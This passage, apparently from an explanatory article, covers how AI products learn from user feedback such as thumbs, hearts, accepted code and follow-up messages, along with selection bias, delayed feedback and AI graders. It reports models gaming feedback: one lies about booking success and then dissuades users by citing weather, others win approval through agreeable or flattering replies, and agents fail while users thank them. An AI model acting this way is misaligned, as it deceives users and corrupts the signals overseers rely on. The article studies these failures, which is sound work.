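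- **Adding safety data.** Even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets, harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario fell little. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** Another language model removed conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about success and began to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

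As with Composer's broken tool calls, discarding a bad example doesn't penalise the behaviour in it. The researchers also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples, but no version of the filter was clearly best.

Simulated users can show that a training method finds and exploits a weakness if one exists, but not how many real people have that weakness, how their ratings would change after being harmed, or how soon they would complain. The researchers describe one of their scenarios as unrealistic, and ethical concerns were part of the reason they did not test the method on real users.

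Some evidence from real users points in the same direction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated analysis to look for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

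The study measured potential harm, because transcripts rarely show what happened afterwards, though some users later wrote that they regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted for them. Other users may want to hand over a decision. The people who leave ratings may also not be typical of all users.

### Who responds, and when?

The four products collect feedback in quite different ways:

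| Product | Reaction | When it arrives | Who gives it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting a suggestion | Almost at once | Everyone who sees one | Accepted code may contain mistakes |
| Cursor's agent | Keeping edits, follow-up messages | Usually within an hour | Users who carry on working | Users may keep code they haven't checked |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs up or down | When a user clicks | Users who choose to rate | Agreeable replies can win approval |
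| Meta AI | Hearts | When a user clicks | Users who choose to react | Warm farewells attract hearts |

Voluntary ratings can give a very inaccurate picture of quality. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system that looked 34% good from its ratings, although an estimate that corrected for who responded put the figure at 83%. If dissatisfied users are $k$ times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the share of positive ratings is

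$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 0.17k}.$$

This equals 34% when $k$ is about 9.5. The formula resembles a propensity problem, except that nobody knows how likely each user was to respond, while a system records the probabilities of its own choices.

If $k$ were the same for every kind of reply, the better reply would still get the better ratings. A learner can go wrong when its replies affect who responds. Suppose a very friendly style satisfies 75% of users but also makes the dissatisfied ones less willing to complain, so that $k$ falls to 3. Its ratings would be 50% positive, and it would look better than the style that satisfies 83%.

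Treating silence as a negative rating causes a different problem. Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as 0, including good replies to people who never use hearts. Their reward model therefore learned which situations attract hearts as well as which replies do.

Another approach is to learn from what users say next. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads the user's next message and scores the previous reply as good, bad or unclear. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns this into a hint about what to change. The system adapted to individual users within about ten sessions, but the users were simulated here too.

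Reading reactions this way works badly when users are polite about failures. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small language models that trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted that day. One judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed about as well as models trained on true outcomes, but they then slowly got worse because clear verdicts were scarce.

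In another of Kongsilp's tests, customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

Longer tasks delay feedback and make it harder to interpret. In bandit problems with delayed feedback, the reward for round $t$ arrives in round $t + d_t$, and the learner doesn't know the delay $d_t$ in advance. With aggregate feedback, the learner sees only the total reward for several rounds. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) studies agents that receive such a total for each task. If an agent takes 50 steps and the user rejects the result, the rejection doesn't show which step was wrong.

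Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to get less frequent but clearer feedback as its tasks grow longer, since users will judge a finished result. In the 2026 talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson described how Cursor handles the problem of assigning blame. During training, Cursor gives the model a written hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools after a failed tool call.

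### Replacing users with graders

Developers can avoid both missing and delayed ratings by having another AI model score the replies. This grader can score any number of possible replies to the same request, including those no user sees, so partial feedback becomes full feedback. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Copilot's latest model for code suggestions learns from a language model's yes-or-no grades. GitHub uses people's reactions later, in A/B tests, to decide whether a new version is good enough to release.

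Robinson describes a similar role for user feedback at Cursor. The company uses thumbs ratings, comments and A/B tests to find weaknesses, then writes better tests and harder training tasks based on them. A trick that wins users' approval has less direct influence on a model trained this way, although it can still affect which version the company releases.

Language models used as graders also make mistakes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases with user feedback. But when other language models compared the results, they often preferred the versions made without it. The graders tended to misjudge the same cases that a model couldn't improve without help. A product trained only on such grades could miss the improvements that users are best placed to suggest.

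Copilot's developers therefore track several reactions. They count dismissed suggestions separately from ignored ones, and they measure how many accepted characters are still in the code after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. These delayed checks catch suggestions that programmers accept and quickly undo, but they would miss a bug that someone finds the following week.

These reactions also depend on how the editor presents a suggestion. With the model unchanged, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing reduced dismissals per user by 22.4%. Dismissals fell by 10.06% when the previous pair of models was replaced with the new one and the editor was also changed, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A learner that treated every dismissal as a judgment of the code would mistake some effects of the editor for problems with the code.

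An early version of the new model sometimes wrote the right code a line or more away from where it belonged. Neither the automated tests nor the A/B tests detected this fault, but developers noticed it while using the model themselves. They added such failures to a set of 19 test cases, which they now use to screen new versions before any user sees them.
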